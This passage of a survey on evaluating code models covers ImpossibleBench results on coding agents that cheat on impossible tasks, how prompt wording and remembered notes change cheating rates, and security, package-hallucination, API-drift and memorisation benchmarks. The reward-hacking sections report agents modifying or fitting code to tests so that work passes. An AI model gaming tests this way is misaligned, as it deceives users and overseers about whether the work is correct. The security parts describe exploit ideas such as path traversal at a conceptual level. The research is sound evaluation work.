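| SWE-bench, one-off | 349 | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | 349 | 54% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | 103 | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | 103 | 1% |

The agent had a full set of tools for working on a real project in SWE-bench but could only submit code and read the feedback in LiveCodeBench, so the gap between the two benchmarks is not purely a difference between tasks. Giving agents more tools on SWE-bench raised both their ordinary scores and their cheating rates.

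On SWE-bench, agents were more likely to cheat on altered versions of easy tasks than on altered versions of difficult ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent has to understand a project even to find a way to cheat.

### Whether the altered tasks are really impossible

A language model wrote the mutations, so some of them did not create a contradiction. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test suite on the project with the original human fix and on the unchanged project. A mutation is valid only if both versions fail, since otherwise the tests still accept a correct solution or let an agent succeed by doing nothing. This filter removed 8.8% of the one-off mutations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions to run, so its mutations were not filtered this way.

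The filter checks that the human fix fails, but not why. A test file that crashes also fails on both versions, so the filter keeps it. These broken files can distort the rate in either direction, because an agent that repairs one may count as a cheat, while an agent that leaves it alone gets credit for restraint that the task never tested. Checking that the human fix fails only at the altered line would catch such files.

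Another weakness of one-off mutations is that the filter compares the altered tests with the human fix, not with the written description, which contains the rule the agent is supposed to follow. OpenAI's reviewers found that some tests in SWE-bench Verified check details that the description never mentions. If the description doesn't specify the wording of an error message and a mutation changes the wording that the test expects, an agent can read the test, use the new wording and pass without breaking any instruction.

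Conflicting mutations largely avoid this problem, because no ordinary program can satisfy both tests whatever the description says. GPT-5's 54% on the conflicting tasks is therefore better evidence of rule-breaking than its 76% on the one-off tasks.

### Wording and the option to stop

Small changes in the instructions had large effects on cheating. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, all of which prohibited modifying the tests. With the loosest, the model had to follow the specification and pass all the tests, while with the strictest it had to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. Between the loosest and strictest prompts, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from more than 85% to 33%. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original tasks.

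The loosest prompt makes contradictory demands, since no correct program can pass every test. A model that passes under this prompt has broken one instruction to obey another, which is only weak evidence that it disregards rules. But the second prompt does not require passing the tests, and both OpenAI models still passed at rates above 85%.

The strict wording made less difference on SWE-bench. Even with a strict prompt's clear instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting tasks, down from 66% with a looser prompt. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50%, down from 55%. All the figures in the table come from strict prompts.

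Zhong and colleagues also let agents report a faulty task to a person, which ended the attempt at once. This option reduced violations more for some models than for others. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's violation rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option lowered performance on the original tasks only slightly. Many of the OpenAI models' violations therefore seem to have occurred because the models had no accepted way to give up.

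Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the ordinary SWE-bench score from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still fit their code to them.

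Evaluators have to decide how to score cheating on ordinary tasks too. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also believes that cheating rates depend on the exact wording of the task and on the prompts in the software that runs the agent.

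### Results for 2026 models

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran the conflicting SWE-bench tasks on five newer Claude models. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had cheating rates of 28% to 30%, and Fable 5's rate was 18%. Opus 4.1's rate was 50% in 2025, so the newer models appear to cheat less. The comparison is approximate because the newer experiment allowed up to 300 messages per attempt, while the original allowed 50 turns.

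Prompt wording still affects how often recent models exploit tests. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's own evaluations, gives rates on a separate set of impossible coding problems. Claude Mythos Preview exploited the tests on 37.5% of these problems with no special prompt and on 20.0% with a prompt against doing so. With the same change in prompt, Opus 4.6's rate fell from 45.0% to 37.5%.

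Liang and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when an agent remembers earlier work. They first gave each model ten sessions of legitimate maintenance. In these sessions the program was correct but the test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. The model kept notes from session to session, often recording a procedure such as updating the test whenever it disagrees with the program. Liang and colleagues then loaded these notes before the impossible tasks:

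| Model | Cheating rate without notes | Change with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 28–30% | up 4 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 28–30% | up 16 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 28–30% | up 19 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 29% | up 45 points, to 74% |
| Fable 5 | 18% | up 1 point, to 19% |

Without notes, Opus 4.8 looked no worse than the other Sonnet and Opus models. With notes it cheated on nearly three-quarters of the tasks, although nobody had told it to break a rule. A cheating rate measured in a fresh session may therefore be a poor predictor of how an agent behaves after months of work on a project.

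### Whether a pass shows intent

ImpossibleBench counts every pass as cheating. Because a correct solution cannot pass a valid conflicting task, a pass shows that the agent's solution is incorrect, but not that the agent knew it was breaking a rule. The notes in the memory experiment came from legitimate repairs, so Opus 4.8 may have been applying a familiar procedure in the wrong place. Misapplying a procedure is still a serious fault in a code model, but it differs from knowingly deceiving the user.

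Zhong and colleagues describe a Django task that called for replacing two outdated option names with current ones. The altered test, however, expected the old name to take priority when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 gave priority to the old name and explained that this would preserve backward compatibility. Programmers often have good reason to keep old options working, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model was making an excuse for passing the test or had honestly misunderstood the task.

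Some passes may not involve exploitation. A few agents passed altered tests that they could not see. Most of them seemed to have written more general code to handle unexpected cases, which happened to satisfy the faulty test.

An agent also has some reason to doubt a specification that conflicts with a test, because such conflicts are common in real benchmarks. An automated audit for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) flagged 387 of the 731 tasks in an established set, and engineers revised these tasks so that the instructions matched the tests and the tests covered the stated requirements. ImpossibleBench reduces this doubt by telling agents that the specification comes first, though an agent may behave differently if it recognises the task as artificial.

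The evidence that the rate reflects a general tendency is stronger than the evidence that any single pass was deliberate. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, in coding environments that rewarded exploiting the tests. Its rate on the altered LiveCodeBench tasks, which were not part of the training, rose from 3% to 38%, an increase that misunderstanding alone would not explain.

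In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard for ordinary benchmarks. They count a pass as a violation only if the record shows how the agent got around the task, that it knowingly chose to do so, and that this affected its grade or was meant to. They put other undeserved passes in a separate category. Two of the researchers independently classified each of 39 passes as legitimate, undeserved or a deliberate violation, and they agreed on 31.

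A low rate on impossible tasks does not guarantee good behavior elsewhere. Fable 5 had the lowest rate of the five Claude models that Liang and colleagues tested, but on SWE-Bench Pro, Luo and colleagues found violations on 36 of the 49 passed tasks (73%) used to compare Claude models. Many violations on this benchmark involved finding the finished fix in the project's version history, a shortcut that is unavailable when a task is impossible because of a contradictory test. The rate for Fable 5.1 was 11%, and GPT-6 Astra had no violations on 96 tasks. Access to project history and the internet varied between agents, which may explain some of these differences.

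## Generating applications and exploits to test security

A program can meet its specification and still be insecure. Functional tests mostly use inputs that an ordinary user would send, while attackers look for inputs that the programmer never considered. Security testing therefore needs a different oracle, and recent benchmarks often use a set of attacks written for each task.

### Why working code can be insecure

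Suppose the library's website lets readers download their receipts. The browser sends a file name, and the program looks for that name in the receipts folder and returns the file. One functional test requests an existing receipt and checks that it arrives, and another requests a missing receipt and checks for an error. The program passes both. But file systems have a notation for "one folder up", and a request that includes it can reach private files elsewhere on the server. To prevent this, the program has to check that the final location is still inside the receipts folder, and neither test reveals that this check is missing.

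Security specialists call this weakness path traversal. It is number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses that the US non-profit MITRE maintains.

The insecure version of a program is often shorter. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler et al., 2025) describes a web calculator that receives an arithmetic expression as text. Most programming languages can run text as code, so a single line can compute the answer, but the server will then also run any other code that a visitor types in. Working calculators that resisted the attacks were 15.1% longer than those that did not. The average difference across all tasks was 5.9%.

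### Static analysers and exploits

A static analyser examines source code without running it and looks for known insecure patterns. In the receipts program, it might flag the line where text from a visitor becomes part of a file location. The same rules apply to any number of programs, so a new task needs no new security tests. An analyser can also examine parts of a program that no test runs.

An analyser raises a false alarm if it does not recognise the programmer's own folder check, and it misses the weakness if it has no rule for the file library that the program uses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an early check of code from GitHub Copilot, in which the analyser CodeQL found the weakness under study in 18.46% of the samples, while people who inspected the code found it in 73.84%.

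Analysers also disagree with each other. In *RiskyPy*, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write one program for each of 101 prompts. The analyser Bandit found no problem in 9.9% of the programs, while Semgrep found none in 32.7%. Changing the analyser could therefore more than triple a benchmark's security score.

Developers can reduce an analyser's findings without making the code much safer. When Kadam compared techniques for improving generated code, the security techniques reduced analyser findings far more often than they raised the share of programs that were both working and secure. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that appear to follow the right security principle but remain open to attack. For instance, the receipts program might reject one way of writing "one folder up" but accept another.

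An exploit is an attack on the running program. To test the receipts program, an evaluator can put a file containing a random word outside the receipts folder, then request that file through the website. If the response contains the word, the program has the weakness. The exploit uses only the website's public interface, so it works whatever language the program is written in.

A successful exploit shows that the program has a weakness, but if the word does not come back, the program may still be open to a request that the exploit did not try.

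### What sec_pass@1 measures

BaxBench uses exploits to test complete web backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. Experts wrote 28 scenarios, each with a specification, functional tests and exploits. A model has to build each scenario in 14 frameworks (ready-made foundations for web programs) across six languages, which makes 392 tasks. Most exploits send requests to the backend. Others inspect what the backend has stored, such as a database containing passwords as readable text.

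The main measure is sec_pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single attempt passes the functional tests and every security test. The functional tests are needed because a program that does nothing would resist every attack.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and 80 pass the functional tests. If exploits succeed against 30 of those 80, pass@1 is 80% and sec_pass@1 is 50%. Adding another exploit may reveal more insecure programs but cannot clear those already found, so sec_pass@1 can only fall or stay the same. This makes it an upper bound on the true share of working, secure programs, which is at most 50% here.

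The bound holds only if the tests never reject a good program. If a faulty exploit wrongly flagged five secure programs in this example, the true share could be as high as 55%.

In the first BaxBench results, from February 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the highest pass@1, at 60%, but o3-mini had the highest sec_pass@1, at 35%. Exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs. A general reminder to follow good security practice considerably improved the security of the reasoning models' code. Naming every relevant weakness in advance improved security further, but the models then generally wrote fewer working programs.

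### How AutoBaxBuilder makes a scenario

Writing a BaxBench scenario by hand takes about three hours. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler et al., 2026) automates this work with a pipeline developed mainly at ETH Zurich and presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. GPT-5, the main generator model, writes the scenario, the functional tests and the exploits.

The pipeline starts by using GPT-5 to create a scenario. GPT-5 receives a target number of endpoints (the separate addresses where a backend accepts requests), some example weaknesses, and the names of existing scenarios to avoid repeating them. It proposes a backend that would be open to attack if a programmer built it carelessly, then writes a formal specification and a plain-language description.

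GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Coder then write draft reference solutions, none of which is assumed to be correct. AutoCodeGen, by contrast, treats its solution's outputs as the correct answers.

GPT-5 next lists the requirements in the specification and writes a functional test for each one. When a solution fails a test, either the solution or the test could be wrong. The pipeline first has GPT-5 try to repair the solution using the program's logs, without access to the test code. Suppose a faulty test for the receipts program requires an error whenever a file name contains a space. If GPT-5 could read that test, it might add a ban on spaces to the solution. The solution would then pass, but both would contain the same mistake. The logs can still reveal real faults, such as a crash or a misused framework.

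In the next phase, GPT-5 also receives the tests and may change them. It checks each solution and test against the specification, combines its verdicts across all the solutions, and decides whether to repair the test or a solution. In one scenario, the backend draws a small badge with a label and a value. The original test required an exact copy of the example image in the specification, although the specification left details such as spacing open. GPT-5 judged the test too strict and replaced it with checks that the image was valid, contained the right text and colour, and was the same each time. If no solution passes all the tests at the end, the pipeline discards the scenario.

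In the last step, GPT-5 looks for possible weaknesses in the specification and in each working solution, and writes an exploit for each one. The pipeline keeps an exploit only if it flags the vulnerable version of a program and does not flag the patched version.

For the receipts program, GPT-5 might start with a solution that has no folder check and confirm that the exploit retrieves the random word. It then adds the check and runs the exploit again to confirm that it now fails. If the original solution is secure, GPT-5 removes the check instead, and the exploit should then succeed. The altered program still has to pass the functional tests, so GPT-5 cannot block the exploit by switching off downloads.

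This comparison catches exploits that never work and exploits that raise an alarm on every program, including the patched version. GPT-5 patches the program using only a description of the weakness. If it also had the exploit's code, it could block that exploit's particular request and leave the weakness in place.

The comparison has limits, because GPT-5 itself judges which version is vulnerable and the exploit only has to work on a few programs. In a scenario about extracting frames from videos, one exploit used an upload address that was not in the specification. It worked on a reference solution that happened to have that address, but it could not detect the weakness in the many other programs that correctly left the address out.

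### Comparison with the experts' tests

To validate the pipeline, von Arx and colleagues had it write new tests and exploits for the 28 BaxBench scenarios. They then ran the same model-written programs against the new set and the experts' original set. GPT-5 could not have memorised the experts' tests because its training data predates BaxBench.

The two sets of functional tests gave the same result for 80.9% of the programs. Von Arx and colleagues examined the four scenarios with the weakest agreement and found mistakes in the experts' tests for two of them. In one, the program had to turn images into an animation. The experts' test read the length of each frame in the wrong unit, so it rejected programs that set the length correctly and passed a few that set it wrongly.

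The specifications for the other two scenarios were ambiguous. One of them, read literally, required people to log in before they could register for an account. The generated test followed this reading, and only three programs passed all the functional tests for that scenario.

The security comparison covered the 2,227 programs that passed both sets of functional tests. The generated exploits missed 164 programs that the experts' exploits had shown to be insecure, or 7.4% of the total. The miss rate among programs that the experts' exploits flagged must be higher, because the total includes programs that resisted both sets of exploits.

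Overall, the generated exploits flagged more than twice as many programs as the experts' exploits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a sec_pass@1 of 60% with the experts' exploits but 44% with the generated ones, while its pass@1 was 81% with either set. Most of the difference probably reflects real weaknesses that the experts' exploits missed, because one researcher inspected all 71 generated exploits and found only one unsound.

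In six scenarios, the generated exploits covered types of weakness that the experts had not tested. The experts had tested a file-search application only for path traversal, but GPT-5 also found that a visitor could make the server run commands. In 11 scenarios, the generated exploits tested for the same weakness as the experts had, but more thoroughly, for example by trying more kinds of input.

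The generated exploits most often missed passwords stored as readable text, because GPT-5 never proposed inspecting the database for them. But GPT-5 overlooked the weakness in only 9% of all 164 misses. In 74%, it wrote a candidate exploit that the pipeline later discarded because it did not reliably separate secure programs from insecure ones. This filter keeps false alarms rare but also removes some useful exploits. That is a reasonable trade for an upper bound, because a false alarm can make the bound wrong, while a missed weakness only makes it looser.

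An exploit for the login scenario can raise a false alarm. It sends a malformed email address and accepts only one error code in reply, although the specification allows two. A program that returns the other code is correct but counts as insecure. All three login programs that had passed the functional tests failed the exploit for this type of weakness.

### AutoBaxBench

Von Arx and colleagues then used the pipeline to create AutoBaxBench, a benchmark of 40 new scenarios, each to be built in the same 14 frameworks. Generating a scenario took about two hours and cost $3.90 on average in model fees, and the whole set cost less than $160. They estimate that a person needs about 15 minutes to check a generated scenario, a twelfth of the time they would need to write one.

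Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had the highest scores:

| Set | Scenarios | Average endpoints | pass@1 | sec_pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 1 | 81% | 36% |
| Medium | 20 | 3 | 84% | 40% |
| Hard | 10 | 5 | 83% | 25% |
| All | 40 | 2.9 | 83% | 36% |

More than half of its working programs therefore had a weakness that an exploit could demonstrate. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed with a sec_pass@1 of around 28%. All these models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The models ranked in a similar order on a second benchmark that von Arx and colleagues built with different generator models.

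The difficulty labels refer to the number of endpoints, and that number made almost no difference to Claude's pass@1. Even the easy set is too hard for small models. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5 7B produced working code on only about 5% of the easy tasks, which leaves few programs to test for security.

Letting a model work as an agent did not solve the problem. When the models could run their code and write their own tests, GPT-5's sec_pass@1 on the BaxBench scenarios with generated tests rose from 48% to 57%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 54% to 49%. The prompts mentioned security in all four cases.

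### How far the exploits can be trusted

AutoBaxBench covers only web backends, so it does not measure the security of other programs, such as command-line tools. Its published scores also leave out exploits for resource exhaustion, in which an attacker makes a server run out of memory or another resource. The generated exploits often sent many requests at once and checked whether memory use rose. But a server legitimately uses more memory when it handles more requests, and protection against floods of requests often belongs in the web server's settings rather than in the program. The experts' exploits for this weakness were also often unreliable.

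Four people, three of them authors of the paper, reviewed 12 scenarios in detail. They rated 97% of the exploits as sound, with 87% agreement. On average, they rated 71% of the exploits likely to catch the weakness in most programs, but they agreed with each other on only 23% of the exploits. The review is therefore good evidence that a successful exploit reveals a real weakness, but weak evidence about how many weaknesses the exploits miss.

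Von Arx and colleagues infer that fixing the unsound exploits could raise sec_pass@1 by at most 3.23 percentage points. The increase could be larger, because each exploit runs against every program in its scenario. AutoBaxBench has roughly 100 exploits, so an error rate of 3% would mean about three faulty ones. If these were in three different scenarios, they could wrongly reject programs on 7.5% of the tasks.

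### Searching for prompts that lead to insecure code

AutoBaxBuilder creates applications where models can make mistakes, but it does not select the ones on which a particular model fails. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searches for harmless requests that lead a given model to write insecure code. A generator model turns examples from the CWE catalogue into ordinary Python tasks and removes any mention of attacks. The model under test writes code for each task, and the pipeline keeps the prompts for which Semgrep finds a weakness in the code.

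The pipeline then explores variations of these prompts. It rephrases a prompt and has the model write several programs, to estimate how often each wording leads to code that Semgrep flags. The chance that the search moves to the new wording is:

chance of moving = min(1, failure rate of new wording / failure rate of current wording)

Suppose the current wording leads to flagged code 40% of the time. The search always switches to a new wording with a rate of 60%, but switches to one with a rate of 20% only half the time. Each step starts from the latest wording rather than the original, so the prompts gradually become more varied while the failure rate stays high. This method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard family of sampling techniques.

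On 250 prompts held back from this second stage, frontier models produced code that Semgrep flagged 23% of the time on average, even when the instructions asked for secure code and named the relevant weakness. But these prompts had also come from the search for failures, so 23% is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary requests. The figure also depends entirely on Semgrep, which can miss weaknesses and raise false alarms.

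Einstein and colleagues also used the prompts they found to write better standing instructions for each model, which reduced flagged code by up to 48%. They used Semgrep both to guide this improvement and to measure it, so some of the reduction may come from code that avoids Semgrep's warnings without being more secure. Running exploits on the same programs would show how much of the reduction reflects better security.

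Chenail-Larcher and colleagues use a similar search to find tasks that suit small models. They keep a prompt only if one small model can write working code for it and another model writes code that an analyser flags. Only 5% to 10% of the programs that two other small models wrote for the 101 kept prompts were free of Bandit warnings, compared with 27% to 30% for prompts that had been too hard for the first small model. The choice of prompts can therefore change a model's apparent security severalfold.

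The search also cannot find faults that the analysers do not detect. Missing permission checks never appeared among the findings, probably because a general rule cannot determine who should have access to what. An exploit can test for such a fault if its author knows the application's access rules.

### Results from late 2026

Newer models write safer code, but they still produce working programs with security flaws. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran 32 models 100 times on each task in CWEval, a set of 119 short tasks with functional and security tests. In all seven model families, the newest flagship wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the oldest one did. Among the newest flagships, the share of programs that worked but failed a security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

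Results are much worse on larger tasks based on real vulnerabilities. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) created 450 tasks by removing the code affected by each of 150 real vulnerabilities at three scales. Agents have to write the missing code from a specification that never mentions security. Six frontier agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%.

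Security experts wrote most of the tests with help from a language model and used the same kind of comparison as AutoBaxBuilder. A security test had to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the fixed code. It also had to fail when the text of the fix was pasted into the vulnerable code as comments. This second requirement catches tests that only look for certain words, a fault the experts had found in many of the original tests.

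Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with large, complicated fixes, so the 25.1% is not a typical rate for everyday programming. Some failures also reflect rules that the specification never stated. For instance, agents almost never passed the tests for exposed information, where they had to work out which data to withhold. They could not ask the client, as a careful developer might.

Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of working code. The model was therefore already capable of avoiding many of its failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only about one percentage point from the same sentence.

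AutoBaxBench programs start from an empty folder, but most real programming adds to existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) adapted 24 AutoBaxBench scenarios to study the effect of the surrounding code. They first had to refine the generated exploits, many of which tested for several weaknesses but reported only the first one they found. They then placed other finished applications beside the one the agent had to write. When those applications were insecure, the share of programs that were both correct and secure was 3.4% lower on average than when there were no other applications.

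The effect was much larger in real C and C++ projects. Across 20 pairs of tasks, the share of secure code was 35.4% lower on average when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure than when it was secure. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the weakness in 69.9% of cases.

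## Generating prompts whose answers can be looked up

Security tests need new exploits for every application, but for some other properties the evaluator can look up the answer. A package registry shows which packages exist, a library's release notes show which functions have been removed, and a training set contains the text that a model might have memorised. The evaluator can then produce thousands of prompts without working out each answer.

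When answers are looked up, the generator model does not judge whether they are correct. If the generator wrongly treats a package as real, the registry still has no entry for it. But the generator still determines the tasks, and the choice of tasks can change the scores considerably.

| Property | Source of the prompts | Oracle | Metric | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented packages | Package descriptions | Package registry | Share of named packages that do not exist | Mismatched names and dates |
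| Outdated interfaces | Release notes | The library version named in the prompt | Share of responses that use the new interface and run | Unstated versions |
| Memorised code and secrets | Openings of known training files | The rest of the file, or a planted string | Share of passages reproduced | Code that a model could write without having seen it |
| Unfair treatment | Descriptions of decisions about people | Outputs for people who differ in one attribute | Share of programs whose output changes | Attributes that may legitimately matter |

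### Packages that do not exist

Most programs use packages, bundles of code that other people have published. Python programmers usually install them from PyPI and JavaScript programmers from npm, public registries to which anyone can upload. A package hallucination is a reference to a package that does not exist. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) gives the example of a model that recommends `securehashlib`, an invented package. An attacker who notices this can register the name and upload code that appears to protect passwords but steals them.

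Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) ran the first large study, *We Have a Package for You!*. They had a language model, Llama-2 70B, turn each of thousands of popular packages' official descriptions into a programming request. They added a similar number of real questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Sixteen models then produced 576,000 code samples. Only 7% of the outputs included an install command, so the team also asked each model which packages its code needed. They looked up every name in lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024.

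The hallucination rate is the number of invented packages divided by the number of packages named. The models named 2.23 million packages and invented 19.7% of them. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. When 500 prompts that had led to an invented name were repeated ten times, 43% of the names came back every time. An attacker can therefore predict many of the invented names worth registering.

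The best commercial models have barely improved since. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models and found rates from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The lowest rate in the 2024 study was 3.59%, for GPT-4 Turbo. The newer open model, DeepSeek V3.2, no longer lagged behind, with a rate of 4.80%. These rates may be too low because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the newer models may have been trained on them.

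The rate of invented package names also depends on whether it is calculated per package mentioned or per response. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned but the lowest share of responses containing one (2.15%), partly because it declined or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. A model that never names a package would get a perfect score on either measure.

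### When the registry misleads

A name can be missing from a registry even though the code is correct. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the example of `google.protobuf`, which Python programmers import under that name but install as `protobuf`. Modules built into the language, such as Python's `math`, are missing too. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight small models to list useful packages. Counting built-in modules as inventions raised the Python hallucination rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements instead, and found no built-in modules among his candidates, so the size of this error depends on how evaluators collect the names.

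Looking up a package name can give the wrong result when the registry data and the model's response come from different dates. If the registry list is older than the response, a package published in between looks invented. If the lookup happens after the response, somebody may have since registered an invented name, which then looks real. Churilov made the first mistake in earlier versions of his paper, which used lists from 2025. For the current version, he queried the live registries in November 2026 and compared each package's creation date with the date of the response, in April. Checking the dates and removing valid import names and impossible package names lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

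About six months later, 25 of the 2,282 distinct names that the models had invented had been registered, at least one of them with malware. Ignoring the registration dates would probably have changed the overall rates very little, but it would have counted the most dangerous names as safe. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) points out that only checking whether a package exists fails once an attacker has registered the name. For the same reason, Spracklen and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound, although valid import names and built-in modules could make a rate too high.

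Even with a perfect registry, the choice of prompts affects both the measured rate of invented package names and the ranking of models. In Churilov's results, about 5% of package mentions were invented names when Llama-2 had written the prompts, compared with 2% to 3% for Stack Overflow questions. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate of the five models on the Stack Overflow questions, but the highest or joint-highest rate on the generated prompts. The generated prompts all start from a package that exists, so they rarely test what a model does when no suitable package is available.

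### Interfaces that have changed

A library's interface is the set of functions it offers and the inputs they accept. Maintainers usually deprecate a function before removing it, meaning they advise against using it while it still works. Release notes record these changes, and Wang and colleagues proposed using the notes as a source of prompts for DataTrust.

The release notes for version 2.4.0 of NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, contain a suitable entry. The maintainers had removed `numpy.trapz`, deprecated since version 2.0, and recommended `numpy.trapezoid` instead. Both functions estimate the area under a curve. A generator model could turn the entry into this prompt:

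> Using NumPy 2.4.0, write a Python function `total_litres(flow)`. The input is a list of water-flow readings in litres per hour, taken one hour apart. Return the total volume in litres, using NumPy's function for the trapezoidal rule.

For readings of 0, 2 and 4, the average flow is 1 litre per hour in the first hour and 3 in the second, so the function should return 4. Suppose three responses differ only in the line that does the calculation:

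```python
return np.trapz(flow)                  # response A
return np.trapezoid(flow, spacing=1)   # response B
return np.trapezoid(flow)              # response C
```

The evaluator runs all three with NumPy 2.4.0 installed. Response A crashes because the function no longer exists. Response B uses the replacement but crashes because `spacing` is an invented parameter (the real one is `dx`). Response C returns 4 and passes.

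*When LLMs Lag Behind* uses two metrics for such results. The adoption rate is the share of responses that try to use the new interface, which is two out of three here. The executable rate is the share of those attempts that run, which is one out of two. Both rates are needed to show that only one response in three is usable.

The study covers 270 changes to Python libraries such as NumPy and pandas. GPT-5 mini extracted the changes from release notes, and two of the researchers checked each one. The prompt above relies on the model already knowing about the change, but the prompts in the study described it. The failures therefore show how well models follow new information, rather than how up to date they are.

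With only the description, the 11 models had an average adoption rate of 74.64% and an executable rate of 42.55%. Adding the official documentation raised these to 92.87% and 66.36%. The share of all responses that both used the new interface and ran rose from about a third to about 60%. Models did worse on changes to an existing function, such as a renamed parameter, than on entirely new functions or replacements for old ones.

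These rates have two weaknesses as measures of correctness. The verdict still depends partly on a model, because GPT-5 mini decided whether a response had adopted the new interface. It agreed with human judgments on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000. The executable rate also measures only whether the code ran, not whether its result was right. A program that passed the wrong list of readings to `np.trapezoid` would count as a success if it ran.

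There is little evidence on current models. All 11 models were trained on data from before December 2023, and the largest open ones had about 34 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Testing newer models requires more recent interface changes, so the test set has to be rebuilt for each generation. *Generative Compilation* (2026) used OpenAI's Codex agent to examine popular Rust packages that had released new versions in the previous six months. The agent wrote 30 tasks that required a changed interface, and the researchers checked them by hand.

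### When the version is unstated

If the prompt about water flow did not mention a version, the lookup would have no single answer:

| NumPy version | `np.trapz` | `np.trapezoid` |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | Works | Crashes, because it does not exist yet |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | Works, with a warning | Works |
| 2.4 | Crashes, because it has been removed | Works |

An evaluator who runs every response on the newest version would penalise a model for code that works on many existing systems. But a model that always uses the newest function writes code that fails on older installations. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests for this by asking for code that works with a specific, often older, version of a library. *When LLMs Lag Behind* cites success rates of only 48% to 51% on this benchmark for the leading models of the time.

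Even when a prompt names the version, an evaluator could mark a deprecated function (the middle row of the table) right or wrong, because it still works but programmers should avoid it. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), the best method on tasks that involved moving code to another version scored 80.49% when deprecated functions counted as correct and 50.00% when they did not. Both scores are valid, but an evaluator has to choose between them before comparing models.

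A prompt that names the version also doesn't test how the model would choose one. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) argues that a model that can write code for a given version may still choose an insecure or incompatible one when the user doesn't specify a version.

### Memorised code

A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce the passage from the text that came before. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) sets out the usual test. The evaluator takes a passage from the training data, gives the model the opening, and checks whether the model continues with the exact text that followed. A script can cut these prompts from the training files, so no generator model has to write them.

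An exact comparison misses code that a model has memorised but written differently. Suppose the library's `late_fee` function was in the training data, and the model is given only its first line, `def late_fee(days):`. The model completes it with a loop that adds up the fee day by day. The text differs from the original, but the function returns the same fee for every number of days. A model not trained on the original would be unlikely to produce the same grace period, daily rate and maximum.

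In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of copying in four open models with published training data. They used a language model to pick out functions with distinctive logic, such as business rules, and gave the tested models each function's opening line and some of the code before it. A coding agent then wrote ten inputs for each function and ran the original and the model's version on them. The two counted as equivalent if they behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs.

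A model can reproduce a function without having memorised it, just as two programmers can write the same routine function independently. Meeus and colleagues therefore gave the same prompts to a reference model, usually an earlier version of the tested model that had not yet trained on the data in question. They counted a function as memorised only if the later model reproduced it and the reference model did not. On one set of Python functions, the later model reproduced 1.6% almost word for word, but the reference model already reproduced 1.2%. Without the comparison, the test would have greatly overstated how much the model had learned from that set.

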